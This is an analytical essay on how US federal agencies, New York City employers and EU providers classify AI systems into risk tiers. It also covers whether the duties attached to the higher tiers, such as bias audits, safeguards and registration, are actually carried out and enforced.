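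The department may have had a legitimate reason for the change. Most people at a research laboratory probably use Copilot to write emails and summarize papers, and an agency is allowed to drop the label when the AI is not a principal basis for a significant decision. But the change also saved the department a lot of work at a convenient time, and outsiders cannot tell which consideration mattered more without knowing the department's reasoning.

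Neither label fits well. Copilot could be high-impact when a manager at the laboratory uses it to choose between job applicants, but not when the same manager uses it to write a speech. Copilot Studio is even harder to label, because its risks depend on agents that staff may not have built yet. Labelling the products high-impact would have applied the safeguards to every email, much as paragraph 12 would in the EU. The new label doesn't show whether anyone at the laboratory uses Copilot for hiring.

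Many agencies face the same choice. In FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*, Eric Ueland, OMB's deputy director for management, says that more than three quarters of the agencies covered by the Chief Financial Officers Act each gave a major chatbot to at least 10,000 employees in 2025. The Act covers the 24 largest agencies, so at least 180,000 federal employees had access to one. By comparison, the 2025 inventory has about 3,600 entries for all the AI that agencies reported individually, from research projects to law enforcement tools.

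Some agencies also published separate lists of the commercial products they use, which show who has bought Copilot or ChatGPT but not what staff do with it. For each widely available chatbot, OMB could ask agencies to report whether they allow, forbid or have found uses in the 15 categories that the 2025 memo presumes to be high-impact, such as hiring and government benefits. That would take one entry per product instead of thousands, and it would give managers a reason to ask their staff about these uses.

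## Whether organizations classify their own systems accurately

When the Energy Department removed the high-impact label from Copilot at Oak Ridge, it may have been correcting a mistake, reasonably interpreting an unclear rule, or avoiding work. The same doubt arises whenever an organization moves its own AI into a lighter tier. Organizations also apply different tests, especially in how much a human reviewer matters.

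### The tests for leaving a tier

Before April 2025, US federal agencies had to apply extra safeguards to AI that would "control or significantly influence" outcomes, according to Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026). The test is now narrower, and the safeguards apply only when the AI's output is a principal basis for the decision. A risk score that a caseworker reads along with five other documents may well influence the decision significantly without being a principal basis for it.

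Brookings words the new test differently from OMB. OMB's memo uses "a principal basis", which allows for several, while Brookings writes "the principal basis", which suggests only one. If an official gives equal weight to a score, an interview and a reference, the score could fall in the tier under OMB's wording but outside it under Brookings's.

Adding a reviewer does not by itself exempt an agency's system from the safeguards, but the reviewer's work still affects how the system is classified, because an official who studies the whole file has grounds for deciding besides the system's output. An agency can say its reviewers are careful, and outsiders have little way to check.

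New York City's test for hiring tools depends even more on what people do with the output. According to *Null Compliance* (2024), a study of Local Law 144, the city considers that software substantially assists or replaces human judgment when the employer relies on its score or ranking alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion that people reached in another way. Two employers could therefore use the same software, and only one would need an audit.

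Under the rule on weights, a hiring tool can seem to fall outside the law because its score has the smallest weight, even when that score effectively determines who gets the job. Suppose an employer gives the software's score 30% of the total and gives the interview and work experience 35% each. If every applicant gets between 70 and 75 for the interview and for experience, while the software's scores run from 20 to 90, the software's score can change an applicant's total by 21 points and the other two criteria together by only 3.5.

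Under EU law, a system's classification depends on the task its provider intends it to do. Article 6(3) of the AI Act exempts a system in a high-risk area if that task fits one of four descriptions, and the European Commission's draft guidelines give examples of each.

| Exempt task | Example that could be exempt | What would go too far |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow procedural task | Filing visa documents in fixed folders and marking exact duplicates | Labelling documents as more or less useful |
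| Improving work that a person has finished | Flagging errors or contradictions in a finished decision | Proposing a substantially different decision |
| Detecting patterns in past decisions | Comparing officials' completed benefit checks with earlier ones | Proposing outcomes for live cases |
| Preparing for an assessment | Showing an official the legal provisions relevant to a claim | Recommending what to do about the claim |

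A system needs to match only one exemption, and its provider does not have to show separately that it is low-risk. In return, the Commission wants authorities to read the exemptions narrowly and to refuse them to software that materially influences decisions.

A human reviewer matters much less here than in the United States, a point the law firm Arthur Cox put first among its takeaways for businesses. A chatbot that recommends a decision on a benefit claim has evaluated the case, so it does not qualify as preparatory, however carefully a caseworker checks the recommendation. Human review matters most in the exemption for detecting patterns, where software may lead an official to reconsider a decision. The official must have finished the original assessment first and must review it thoroughly the second time.

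A system that profiles people cannot qualify for any of the four exemptions. Profiling means using software to evaluate someone's health, reliability, performance at work or other personal aspects from their data. The Commission gives the example of software that compares recruiters' decisions with past patterns. It might have been exempt, but it remains high-risk because it also evaluates the recruiters' own characteristics. Sorting people by age or height is not necessarily profiling if the software draws no conclusions from it. A tool that scores job applicants almost always profiles them, so its provider can rarely claim an exemption.

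The table compares the rules by showing where one such tool would fall if each set applied to the same employer.

| What the manager does with the score | US test until 2025 | Current US test | New York City | EU draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rejects everyone below a cut-off | In the tier | In the tier | Inside the law | High-risk |
| Gives it the same weight as an interview and a reference | Probably in the tier | Unclear | Outside the law | High-risk |
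| Looks at it after deciding and never changes the decision | Probably not in the tier | Not in the tier | Outside the law | High-risk |

The EU's classification does not depend on how each manager uses the tool, because the provider has to classify it before selling it, when it cannot know what managers will do. This imposes duties on a tool that some customers barely use, but it also stops providers from avoiding those duties by promising that customers will be careful. That seems an advantage for self-classification, since promises about human judgment are hard to check.

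### What happened to the labels on federal AI

Agencies classified many of the same uses before and after the US test changed, which allows a rough comparison. In 2024 they flagged 351 uses as rights-impacting or safety-impacting, or 16.5% of their inventories, according to Brookings. In 2025 they flagged 445 as high-impact, or 12.3%. The number rose because agencies reported many more uses overall.

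More than a third of the fall in the flagged share comes from NASA's new entries, rather than from agencies removing labels. NASA's inventory grew from 18 uses to 425, mostly because it began to include research projects, and FedScoop reports that only one of its uses is high-impact. Without NASA, the flagged share in 2025 would have been about 13.9%. New entries from other agencies may explain some of the rest of the fall.

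A better comparison follows the same uses from one year to the next, and Brookings could match more than 1,000 of them by agency and name. Of the matched uses that agencies had flagged in 2024, 175 (85%) kept a label and 32 lost it. For more than half of those 32, the agency's reason was that the AI was not the principal basis for a decision. Eight uses became high-impact for the first time, including some in health care billing and diagnosis.

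Most agencies therefore did not use the new definition to clear out their lists. But the comparison covers only 207 of the 351 uses flagged in 2024. The other 144 had no match, partly because some agencies do not give their uses lasting identification numbers. Agencies may have retired or renamed many of them. If agencies were more likely to rename uses they downgraded, the true share that kept a label is lower than the measured 85%, though there is no evidence of this.

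The 32 uses that lost their labels include nine in law enforcement at the Justice Department. Some of the downgraded uses apply machine learning to rank threats by urgency at FBI field offices. An agent decides what to do about each threat, so the department could reasonably say that the software is not a principal basis for that decision. But the ranking may determine which threats agents reach in time, which is surely a significant influence. The label could therefore have been right under the old test and wrong under the new one. If the FBI's software needs safeguards, the people who wrote the test are probably more to blame than the officials who applied it.

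The 2025 inventory also has a new category, with 110 entries, for uses that are on OMB's list of presumed high-impact uses but that the agency judged not to be high-impact. If all 445 high-impact uses were also on that list, agencies would have judged about one in five of the presumed uses not to be high-impact. The real proportion is probably higher, because some high-impact uses are likely to be outside the list.

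Valerie Wirtschafter, who analysed the inventory for Brookings, told FedScoop that many agencies relied here too on the "principal basis" wording, which she called "extremely narrow". Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's AI policy, thinks the wording confuses some officials and gives others a loophole. She thinks it would be easier to ask whether the AI is part of the decision-making process at all. That test would be close to Canada's rule and leave officials less to argue about, but it would also put many more minor uses under the safeguards unless OMB added lighter tiers.

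Several agencies changed their inventories around the April 2026 deadline for applying the safeguards, and some removed high-impact labels. As at Oak Ridge, the timing does not show why they made these changes, because many officials also first look closely at what a tool does around a deadline.

Label changes also don't include risky uses that agencies never flagged. The Department of Health and Human Services has the largest agency inventory but flags very little of it, which FedScoop found surprising given the department's work in public health. The department may be right about each use, but a use that was never flagged would not be among the 32 downgrades and might not be among the 110 cleared uses either.

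### New York City and null compliance

Federal agencies have to list most of their AI, but a New York employer that decides that Local Law 144 does not cover its hiring software does not have to tell anyone. Researchers therefore had to look for disclosures from employers that had decided they were covered.

For *Null Compliance*, 155 students at Cornell University searched for disclosures by 391 employers in October and November 2023, about four months after the law took effect. The researchers trained the students for an hour to search as a job seeker would. The students spent up to 30 minutes on each employer, looking through its website and its pages on LinkedIn and Indeed, and saved anything that might be a bias audit or a notice to candidates. When the researchers checked these documents, only 31% of the possible audit reports were audit reports.

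The study found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York City at the time, 14 (about 5%) had published reports and 12 (about 4%) had published notices. Only 11 employers in the whole sample had published both.

The sample came mainly from employers that had hired recent Cornell graduates and from large internship providers, so it leans toward professional jobs. The researchers also added employers whose audits they had found in a pilot study before drawing a random sample from the list, which probably made the rates a little higher than they would be for employers in general. The law allows employers to send notices only to applicants, and the students could not see those notices because they did not submit applications.

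The study cannot show that the 95% of employers for which it found no audit report were breaking the law. Such an employer may not use hiring software, may not have heard of the law, or may have decided that its tool is not covered. It may also still be looking for an auditor, may have kept its audit results private, or may have posted the report where nobody would find it. The researchers call this null compliance, meaning that outsiders cannot tell whether a missing disclosure breaks the law or the law does not apply.

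The number of employers whose tools the law covers is unknown. If half of the 267 employers advertising in the city used such tools, the 14 published reports would mean that about 10% of covered employers had posted an audit. If only 27 used them, the rate would be 52%. The search results are therefore consistent with either widespread violation or fairly decent compliance, and a larger team of students would not have changed this.

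Consumer Reports then emailed the employers, and 26 replied. Of these, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Two others supplied audit reports that the students had missed, and one company had stopped using its tools for jobs in New York City. The replies show how much depends on employers' own decisions about whether the law covers them, but the researchers could not check whether the 23 were right.

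Some employers' public statements suggest that they misunderstood the law. A few told applicants that they did not rely solely on automated tools, but that does not exempt them, because the law also covers a score that counts for more than any other criterion. Another employer published a bias audit with a long disclaimer arguing that the law did not cover its tool. That company may have complied when it didn't need to, and such over-compliance makes it even harder to estimate how many employers the law covers.

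There are also signs that employers held back bad results. The audits divide each group's selection rate by the highest group's rate, and a ratio below 0.8 is a common warning sign in US discrimination cases. Only nine of the 386 published ratios were below 0.8. Yet in interviews for a companion study, auditors said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below that level. Several had clients who paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to publish it. Before the students began, one employer had taken down a report with two ratios below 0.8.

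Employers have a clear reason to hide poor audit results. Publishing a low impact ratio gives evidence to anyone who wants to sue, and a discrimination case can cost much more than the fine, which *Null Compliance* puts at a theoretical maximum of $547,500 a year. However, the auditors' clients knew that the law covered their tools, so they were hiding results rather than misclassifying software. An employer can avoid the audit altogether, and less visibly, by deciding that its tool is not covered.

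The city's enforcement department cannot investigate on its own initiative, so it depends on complaints. When the study came out, the researchers knew of none. Applicants can hardly complain about software they don't know an employer uses. The New York State Comptroller has since audited the city's enforcement, but a simpler improvement would be to require a short public statement from every employer that uses software to score candidates. An employer that considered its tool exempt would have to give its reason. Honest mistakes would then be visible, and a company could hide its tool only by lying.

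### Whether exempt systems in the EU must be on a register

The EU's AI Act requires providers to register in a public database the systems they exempt under Article 6(3). In its November 2025 Digital Omnibus proposal, the European Commission sought to abolish this duty and keep only the provider's written assessment.

Its main argument was cost. The Commission estimated that registration would take a company no more than two and a half hours and cost €100, according to epicenter.works' *A call to EU legislators*, an open letter from 52 organizations and eight individuals. The signatories, including the European consumer organization BEUC and Norway's equality ombud, thought this saving far too small to justify the loss of oversight. Without registration, authorities would not know which companies had exempted themselves or whom to ask for an assessment. Nor could anyone notice if one country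 had 3,000 exemptions and another had six. The letter added that careless companies could undercut those that took on the full duties.

Given the Commission's own estimate of the cost, the signatories had much the better argument. The register exists because nobody but the provider has yet checked whether an exemption applies. The Commission's position makes some sense, since a correctly exempted system is harmless and it seems odd to require its provider to register.

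The Parliament and the Council kept the registration duty but shortened the entry. Recital 22 of the European Union's final law calls registration crucial for market surveillance and public accountability, and describes the shorter version as more proportionate. According to EDRi, providers no longer have to publish their reasons for the exemption or list the countries where they sell the system. The public will therefore see that a hiring tool is exempt but not why, and it will be much harder to make the comparison between countries that the open letter called for.

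The authorities lose less, since they can still ask for the full assessment. They can also order a provider to comply with the high-risk rules, and fine one that misclassified its system to avoid them. The Commission encourages organizations buying AI to check the register too. A benefits office that found the software it planned to buy in the register could ask the company for its reasons before signing the contract, and refuse to buy if the answer was poor.

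The register has a larger gap for general-purpose systems. It covers systems that fall within a high-risk use but qualify for an exemption. A chatbot company that decides its product has no high-risk purpose needs no exemption and has nothing to register. Most chatbot companies would probably prefer this route. Outsiders would then be in roughly the same position as the Cornell students, and would have to compare the company's advertising with its terms of service to judge whether it had consistently excluded high-risk uses.

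Supervision of the largest chatbots should be more consistent. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the Omnibus gives the AI Office sole responsibility for systems whose provider, or another company in the same group, also made the underlying model. The AI Office would therefore normally check how OpenAI classifies ChatGPT. A national authority would usually check a smaller company that built a chatbot on OpenAI's model, so two countries might reach different answers about similar products. Since the high-risk rules have not started, there is no real record of exemptions yet.

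### When different people classify the same systems

Even if every organization were honest, they would still disagree about how to classify some systems. The best evidence comes from a small experiment on a draft of the AI Act. Hanif (2023), in *Enhancing AI Systems Classification Framework*, asked 16 people, some with legal backgrounds, to classify a set of AI systems, first using only the text of the draft and then using a decision tree, a series of questions that leads to a tier.

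The people with legal backgrounds agreed with each other more often and worked faster than the other group. Both groups struggled with borderline systems, mainly because the definitions were unclear and the descriptions lacked context. The decision tree helped only slightly overall. Hanif's example of an ambiguous case is a social robot used in treating patients, which could be classified as high-risk or as subject only to transparency duties. The thesis also cites a finding that 40% of classifications of AI used in business functions remained unclear.

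These results are modest evidence because there were few participants and the Act has since changed. The journal version, *Navigating the EU AI Act Maze using a Decision-Tree Approach* (Hanif, Constantino and colleagues, 2024), reports that the decision tree made people without legal training faster and more accurate. The tree also helped participants justify decisions they had made intuitively. That is useful for paperwork but a little worrying, since a provider that has already decided its system is exempt could use the same questions to justify that decision.

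In *Self-Service or Not*, a larger study based on the final Act, Schnitzer, Hoeving and Zillner (2026) had 78 employees of a company with more than 100,000 staff use an online tool to classify real AI products from their own work. Researchers watched 11 of them, and the other 67 worked alone. Of those 67, 21 reported difficulty with particular questions. Nine of these 21 named the question about whether EU product laws require an outside safety check. Answering it requires knowledge of 20 different laws.

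Researchers observed that participants whose systems had many functions or were still in development often struggled to classify them confidently. This is consistent with the difficulty of classifying chatbots. Some participants also overstated their systems' risk. When the tool asked about banned practices, several considered possible misuse instead of the system's intended purpose, which often led them to the wrong tier.

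Each person classified a different system, so the study cannot show how often two people would agree. It does show that well-meaning employees can misclassify systems, and that their errors do not always favor the company. No study seems to have asked several law firms to classify the same products under the final Act, which would be the most useful test of whether disputes come from the wording.

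Honest confusion should produce mistakes in both directions, whereas gaming should mostly move systems into lighter tiers. Federal agencies removed 32 labels and added eight, but this is only weak evidence of gaming because they were applying a narrower test, under which honest officials would also have removed more labels than they added. The New York figures are even harder to interpret because nobody recorded the employers' decisions. The clearest signs of deliberate avoidance are the unpublished audits that auditors described in interviews, not the count of missing reports.

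OMB could check how accurately agencies classify their systems by having two outside reviewers reassess the 110 federal uses that agencies presumed high-impact and then cleared. The reviewers would not know the agencies' decisions, and 110 files is few enough for them to read every one. If they often disagreed with each other, the wording of the test would be the main problem. If they agreed with each other but put many of the cleared uses back in the high-impact tier, agencies would be clearing uses too easily. Proving that an agency did so on purpose would require other evidence, such as emails or interviews.

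## Whether high-tier duties are carried out and checked

Once an organization accepts that its AI belongs in the upper tier, it still has to do the testing, reviews and notices, and somebody has to check that it did. The best evidence on this comes from US federal agencies, which had until 3 April 2026 to put safeguards in place, and from New York City, which has regulated hiring software since July 2023. The EU postponed its high-risk duties and Colorado repealed its law before it took effect, so those cases show more about why such duties stall than about whether organizations carry them out.

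Only some of the failures come from the tiers. An agency can escape a duty by relabelling a use only if the rule has tiers, but under any rule an agency can miss a deadline or a regulator can lose a complaint.

### Federal agencies at the April 2026 deadline

OMB gave agencies a year to apply the minimum practices to their high-impact uses and told them to "safely discontinue" any use that did not comply. FedScoop asked 28 agencies what they had done. The table lists the agencies whose answers or inventories FedScoop described.

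| Agency | High-impact uses | Position just after the deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Veterans Affairs | 90 deployed | Filled in every safeguard field; retired four uses or moved them back to pre-deployment |
| Labor | 1 | Reported full compliance |
| NASA | 1 | Reported full compliance, but its inventory showed unfinished work |
| State | 2, after retiring a third | Some practices in place; no information on appeals |
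| Environmental Protection Agency | 1 deployed | Some practices missing; had relabelled another use |
| Energy | None still deployed | Had relabelled both deployed uses |
| General Services Administration | Unknown | Published an inventory without risk levels |
| National Science Foundation, Nuclear Regulatory Commission, Small Business Administration | None identified | Nothing to do |
| Homeland Security, Justice, Health and Human Services, Commerce, Transportation | Varies | No updated inventory and no reply |

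Veterans Affairs has the best record. Its 90 uses include software that helps staff review colonoscopies and breast exams. A tool that looks for signs of disease in one kind of image has a clear purpose, so the department knows what to test and which patients a mistake would affect. Use tiers work best for this kind of AI. However, the department reported on its own work, and no outsider appears to have checked its answers.

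NASA's entry shows why someone should check whether agencies have the required safeguards in place. A spokesperson said that the agency's only high-impact use had the proper safeguards, but the inventory listed its monitoring plan as in progress and its independent review as incomplete. The Environmental Protection Agency, which had one deployed high-impact use, admitted that it was still working through its uses. The memo required it to stop using that AI until the safeguards were complete, unless it had a waiver. OMB does not appear to have ordered any agency to stop using such a system.

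The Labor Department's only high-impact use is software that removes personal details from documents. The FBI treats its similar redaction tools as low-impact, according to FEDagent's *DOJ Expands AI Use for Law Enforcement*. One agency is probably misreading the test for high impact, or the tools differ in a way the public descriptions don't show.

An agency with few high-impact uses has little to do at a deadline, which helps explain why the Department of Health and Human Services could miss the deadline so easily. FedScoop's *Fewer than 1% of HHS’s AI uses are ‘high impact.’* found that the department had put only two of nearly 450 uses in the tier and listed both as not yet deployed. Homeland Security put 23% of its uses in the tier, Justice 36% and Veterans Affairs 59%. In one of its two entries, Health and Human Services reported that a contractor began using the tool in 2024, which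 is hard to reconcile with "pre-deployment".

Another of the department's tools handles reports about the safety of children who have left government care. Staff receive hundreds a day and have a backlog. In 2024 the department labelled the tool safety-impacting and said it would recommend which reports to read first. The 2025 inventory lists a very similar tool that extracts facts from the reports and checks that they are complete. The entry doesn't mention priorities or label the tool high-impact. Outsiders cannot tell whether the department removed the ranking or changed only the description. If it removed the ranking, the lighter tier may be right. If it didn't, the software may still affect how quickly someone reads a report about a child in danger, without the safeguards. Unlike a missed deadline, this problem exists only because the duties depend on how the agency describes the use.

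The Small Business Administration found no high-impact uses. Bracken (2026), in *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game*, later reported in September that the agency's inspector general wanted it to classify high-impact uses better and set up an AI governance board. An agency can therefore have nothing to do at the deadline because it has not classified its uses properly.

Agencies barely used waivers. FedScoop found one in use, at Energy's Los Alamos National Laboratory, for a tool that searches documents for lessons from past work. The department waived the tool's independent review, which was not required because the department classed the tool as not high-impact. The low number of waivers is weak evidence of compliance, because an agency that wants to avoid the duties can remove all of them by relabelling a use as not high-impact, while a waiver removes only the duties it covers.

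### Homeland Security's late inventory

The most worrying gap in April was at the Department of Homeland Security, which had not published an update showing whether its Mobile Fortify app met the minimum practices. Officers use the app to photograph people and confirm their identity by looking for a biometric match in a database. The department classes the app as high-impact, and a false match could lead officers to detain the wrong person. A partial government shutdown had limited the department's work for more than 50 days, which explains some of the delay, but it had known about the deadline for a year.

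The Department of Homeland Security updated its AI inventory in July. According to FedScoop's *Homeland Security's updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026), the department had more than 50 high-impact uses at various stages and had filled in most of the missing safeguard sections. It did not say whether the tools had run without those safeguards between April and July.

Several other changes removed duties or the record of them. Customs and Border Protection downgraded a mobile identity tool for travelers without giving a reason, and deleted the safeguard information it had already published. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) moved software that reads license plates back to the pilot stage and deleted its safeguard fields, all of which had read "in progress". Small, short pilots are exempt, but the department had said this tool became operational in September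 2025. Agencies are also supposed to apply the practices in pilots where feasible.

ICE also changed the listed status of a translation tool used in immigration interviews from pre-deployment to deployed, with a start date of June 2025. For about a year, therefore, the public record had either omitted the tool's start or listed the tool as not yet in use. Safeguards for high-impact uses depend on deployment stage as well as tier, so listing the wrong stage can hide a missing safeguard, as listing the wrong tier can.

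Other signs were better. The Transportation Security Administration reclassified a screening tool as high-impact and described its safeguards, but called an appeal process "not applicable", which is odd for a tool that could affect whether someone may travel. ICE retired two high-impact tools. One, Hurricane Score, had been used since 2019 to rate how likely people in immigration proceedings were to disappear, on a scale of one to five. The other screened résumés and had been in use only since January 2026. If ICE retired them because they could not meet the minimum practices, the tier worked as intended, but the department gave no reason. Valerie Wirtschafter of Brookings guessed that the score had not been much help.

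### Missing information and missing safeguards

Brookings found that more than 85% of the deployed high-impact uses in the 2025 inventory lacked some required information about safeguards. Some of these uses may have had the safeguards anyway, since an official could have tested a tool properly and left the field blank. The inventory also came out before the April deadline, when agencies could still be finishing the work.

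The figure also depends on the number of fields. A deployed high-impact use has nine fields on safeguards. If agencies filled in each field for 80% of uses and the gaps fell at random, about 13% of uses (0.8⁹) would have all nine filled in, and 87% would have at least one gap. Agencies that left almost every field blank could produce the same figure. Counting the blank fields for each use would show which case is closer to the truth.

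Some agencies did report that they had not done the work. Before the deadline, the FBI had not completed the required impact assessments for its nine high-impact uses, which include facial recognition, according to FEDagent. Other parts of the Justice Department had not finished theirs either. An agency's own report that it has not done an assessment is much stronger evidence than a blank field.

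A completed field is only weak evidence that an agency carried out the duty. Schneier on Security's *AI Use by the US Government Is Ballooning* notes that a typical description in the inventory is one sentence long, and that agencies generally do not consult the public. A sentence saying that an agency tested a benefits tool does not show how often the tool was wrong, or for whom. An inspector general can ask for the test report, so audits like the one at the Small Business Administration are more useful than having agencies fill in more forms.

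Poor records also predate the current tier. In December 2023 GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, told 15 agencies to correct or complete their AI inventories. The Biden administration introduced the rights-impacting and safety-impacting labels later, in a 2024 memo, so neither those labels nor the tier that replaced them can have caused the problem. The tier does make a bad inventory more harmful, because an agency cannot apply safeguards to a use it has not listed.

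### What New York City's employers published

Because of null compliance, nobody knows how many employers ignore New York City's hiring law, but the bias audits that employers did publish show how well those employers carried out the duty. For *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) spent hundreds of hours collecting every audit they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024. They found 116, in 44 reports posted by 31 organizations.

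Researchers found audits for about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies by revenue. According to an industry report, more than 98% of these companies use software to track job applicants. The 2% is not a compliance rate, because that software does not always score people and some of the companies may not hire in New York.

The law lets auditors use records of a tool's real decisions or, if there are too few, test data. Three quarters of the reports used real records, 16% used test data, and the type was unclear in the rest. A few audits used test data with randomly generated applicant scores, which would make the groups look roughly equal however biased the tool was.

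Real records have problems too, because auditors may pool them from several employers. Suppose 20 companies use the same tool, and 19 interview everyone who scores above 50 while the last interviews only those above 90. If the tool's highest scores go overwhelmingly to one group, the last company will mostly interview that group, but a pooled audit will mostly describe the other 19. The last company can still post that audit and comply. Gerchick and colleagues found that reports from JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington on tools from the vendor HireVue probably shared results from the same analyses, which would be lawful.

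In 53% of the audits, at least one group's selection rate was less than 0.8 times the comparison group's rate, the usual warning sign for discrimination. In the earlier Cornell study, 96% of the published ratios were above 0.8. The two percentages can't be compared directly, because an audit reports many ratios and counts toward the 53% if even one is low. A low ratio does not break New York's law, which requires employers to publish the figures but sets no minimum.

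Missing information about applicants may matter more than the published ratios. In 83% of the audits, the auditor did not know the race or sex of some applicants and had to leave them out. The researchers worked out how far this could change a group's selection rate:

selected ÷ (applied + x) ≤ selection rate ≤ (selected + x) ÷ (applied + x)

Here "selected" and "applied" count the people known to belong to the group, and x is the number of people whose group is unknown. Suppose a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women, so the ratio of women's selection rate to men's is 0.9. Another 30 applicants did not give their sex. If all 30 were women and the tool rejected them, women's selection rate would be 45 out of 130, or about 35%, and the ratio would fall to 0.69. If all 30 were women and the tool selected them, the rate would be about 58% and the ratio 1.15. The published ratio of 0.9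 therefore does not rule out a problem.

Under this extreme assumption, 70% of the ratios could fall below 0.8. The researchers accept that the missing applicants are unlikely to come from a single group. If they had the same make-up as the known applicants, the share would be 28%, which would still leave many clean results uncertain.

In 86% of the audits, the researchers also could not find the date when the employer first used the tool, which the law requires employers to disclose. They found a 2024 follow-up report for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023. The other employers may have stopped using their tools or let the yearly audit lapse. Several employers posted a new report at the same address as the old one, which erased the earlier result.

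Gerchick and colleagues attribute only a small part of these problems to employers breaking the rules. Most of the audits followed the law and were still poor evidence about bias. The duty itself is badly designed, and requiring every employer in the city to publish an audit would not fix that. Better instructions on data would help more than changing which employers the law covers.

### How the city checked the employers

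The New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, examined New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law from July 2023 to June 2025 and published the results in December 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had reviewed bias audits from 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential problems.

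The 32 companies came from Cornell researchers' and the American Civil Liberties Union's lists of employers with published audits, according to Timko and Schmidt in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. They had all made some effort to comply, so the city missed most of the possible violations among the employers that were easiest to check. The 17 possible violations include doubts about the auditors' independence, the data and the way companies posted their results. One company may account for several of them, so the count does not show that 17 of the 32 companies broke the law.

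The complaint process also worked poorly. The auditors made test calls to the city's 311 line, which takes residents' questions and complaints, and three quarters of the calls never reached the department. An operator told one caller to complain to the employer that was supposedly breaking the law. The auditors also found that the department had not studied why it received so few complaints.

The department has mostly waited for complaints, although the Comptroller's auditors found that the law lets it look for violations itself. The tier is therefore less to blame for weak enforcement. Employers can avoid disclosing a tool by deciding that the law does not cover it, but the city could have asked large employers what software they use. The department also ignored its own workbook for investigations and did not consult the city's technology office on possible violations.

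The department replied that there was no evidence of widespread violations and that its resources were limited. It accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part, and promised better complaint handling, interviews with employers and demonstrations of their tools. But it refused to study the shortage of complaints, to set up a process for finding violations without them, or to fully investigate the auditors' 17 cases. Employers that publish an audit can therefore expect closer attention than those that publish nothing, which are still fairly unlikely to face enforcement. Timko and Schmidt think employers should prepare for stronger enforcement, though their firm, DCI Consulting, sells bias audits and produced about a fifth of the reports that Gerchick and colleagues collected.

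The Comptroller audits city agencies' general use of AI separately from the hiring law's disclosure rules for employers. Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026) describes a follow-up to a 2023 audit that found "incomplete and ad hoc approaches". By April 2026 the city had defined AI, issued preliminary guidance on generative tools and started assessing risks. It still had no complete inventory and no formal way for the public to raise concerns, and agencies could choose whether to have a tool assessed. The city must now create an Office of Algorithmic Accountability to do much of this work. The office was due by June, but by September the city had announced little beyond a budget for six positions.

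### Why the EU postponed its high-risk duties

The EU's high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. The Council gave final approval to a postponement on 29 June, and the amending law took effect on 27 July, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026).

The preamble to the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) attributes the delay of the AI Act's high-tier duties to late technical standards and late national authorities. Standards matter because the Act states its duties in general terms. A company that sells hiring software has to make it suitably accurate, but the Act does not say how to measure accuracy or how many errors are too many. A standard would give the company a procedure, and following it would create a legal presumption of compliance. Without one, each company has to guess, and a cautious company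 may pay for tests that the final standard does not require. Lawmakers decided that keeping the original date was not worth the extra cost.

Among the systems on the Annex III list, only biometric ones can need an outside assessment before sale. A company selling software to rank job applicants or judge benefit claims checks its own compliance, so the national authority is the main outside check. If the duties had started on time, nobody could have enforced them in a country without a working authority.

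Any rule that depends on standards and inspectors could have run late for these reasons. But the tiers added a delay of their own, because they needed guidelines on which systems are high-risk. A rule that applied to every chatbot would not have needed them. The Commission published its draft guidelines on 19 May 2026, less than eleven weeks before the duties were supposed to start. A company could hardly prepare for the high-risk duties while it was unsure whether its chatbot was high-risk.

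The new start dates of December 2027 and August 2028 are fixed (Council of the EU, *Council gives final green light to simplify and streamline rules*, 2026), so the duties will apply then even if the standards are late again, unless lawmakers intervene a second time. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance on monitoring high-risk systems after sale, which could leave companies only three months to use it before the first start date.

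Many systems already on the market will stay exempt from the duties after that. One unit lawfully sold before the deadline exempts later units of the same type, as long as the design does not change significantly. This makes some sense for a lift or a medical scanner, which may stay the same for years, but chatbot companies replace the underlying model every few months. The law is unclear on whether putting a better model in the same chatbot is a significant change in design, and the answer will determine how long a chatbot used as an office assistant can stay exempt.

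Lawmakers can weaken duties that apply regardless of risk tier, just as they can weaken high-risk duties. The Act had required all providers and deployers to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough. Lawmakers thought this was too burdensome for small companies, so providers and deployers now have to take measures to support that understanding instead.

One amendment in the Omnibus could make future audits better than New York's. The Act already let providers of high-risk systems use sensitive data, such as a person's ethnicity, to find and correct bias under strict conditions. The amendment extends this permission to deployers and to systems outside the high-risk tier, where strictly necessary. An employer could then check a tool that its provider considers exempt, but it would still have to get the data from applicants, who may not want to give it.

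### What became of Colorado's law

Colorado passed an AI Act in 2024 that resembled the EU's. It required developers and deployers of "high-risk" systems to use reasonable care, and it required annual impact assessments, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*. Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement, SB 26-189, on 14 May 2026. The original was due to start on 30 June, so it never took effect (Morrison Foerster, 2026).

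Colorado's new law still regulates uses of AI. It covers automated technology that materially influences "consequential decisions" about consumers, and requires companies to keep records and tell people about the technology, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). It drops the old law's duty of care and annual assessments. Only the attorney general can enforce it, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, unless a lawsuit by Elon Musk's company x.AI delays it.

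EPIC, a US privacy organization, criticizes the replacement because it exempts many of the industries most likely to use such technology and does not let people sue. People it does cover can correct wrong personal data and, in some cases, ask a human to reconsider a decision. These rights may help a rejected applicant more than an impact assessment they never see. But one person's appeal is unlikely to reveal that a tool rejects a whole group too often, which regular testing could.

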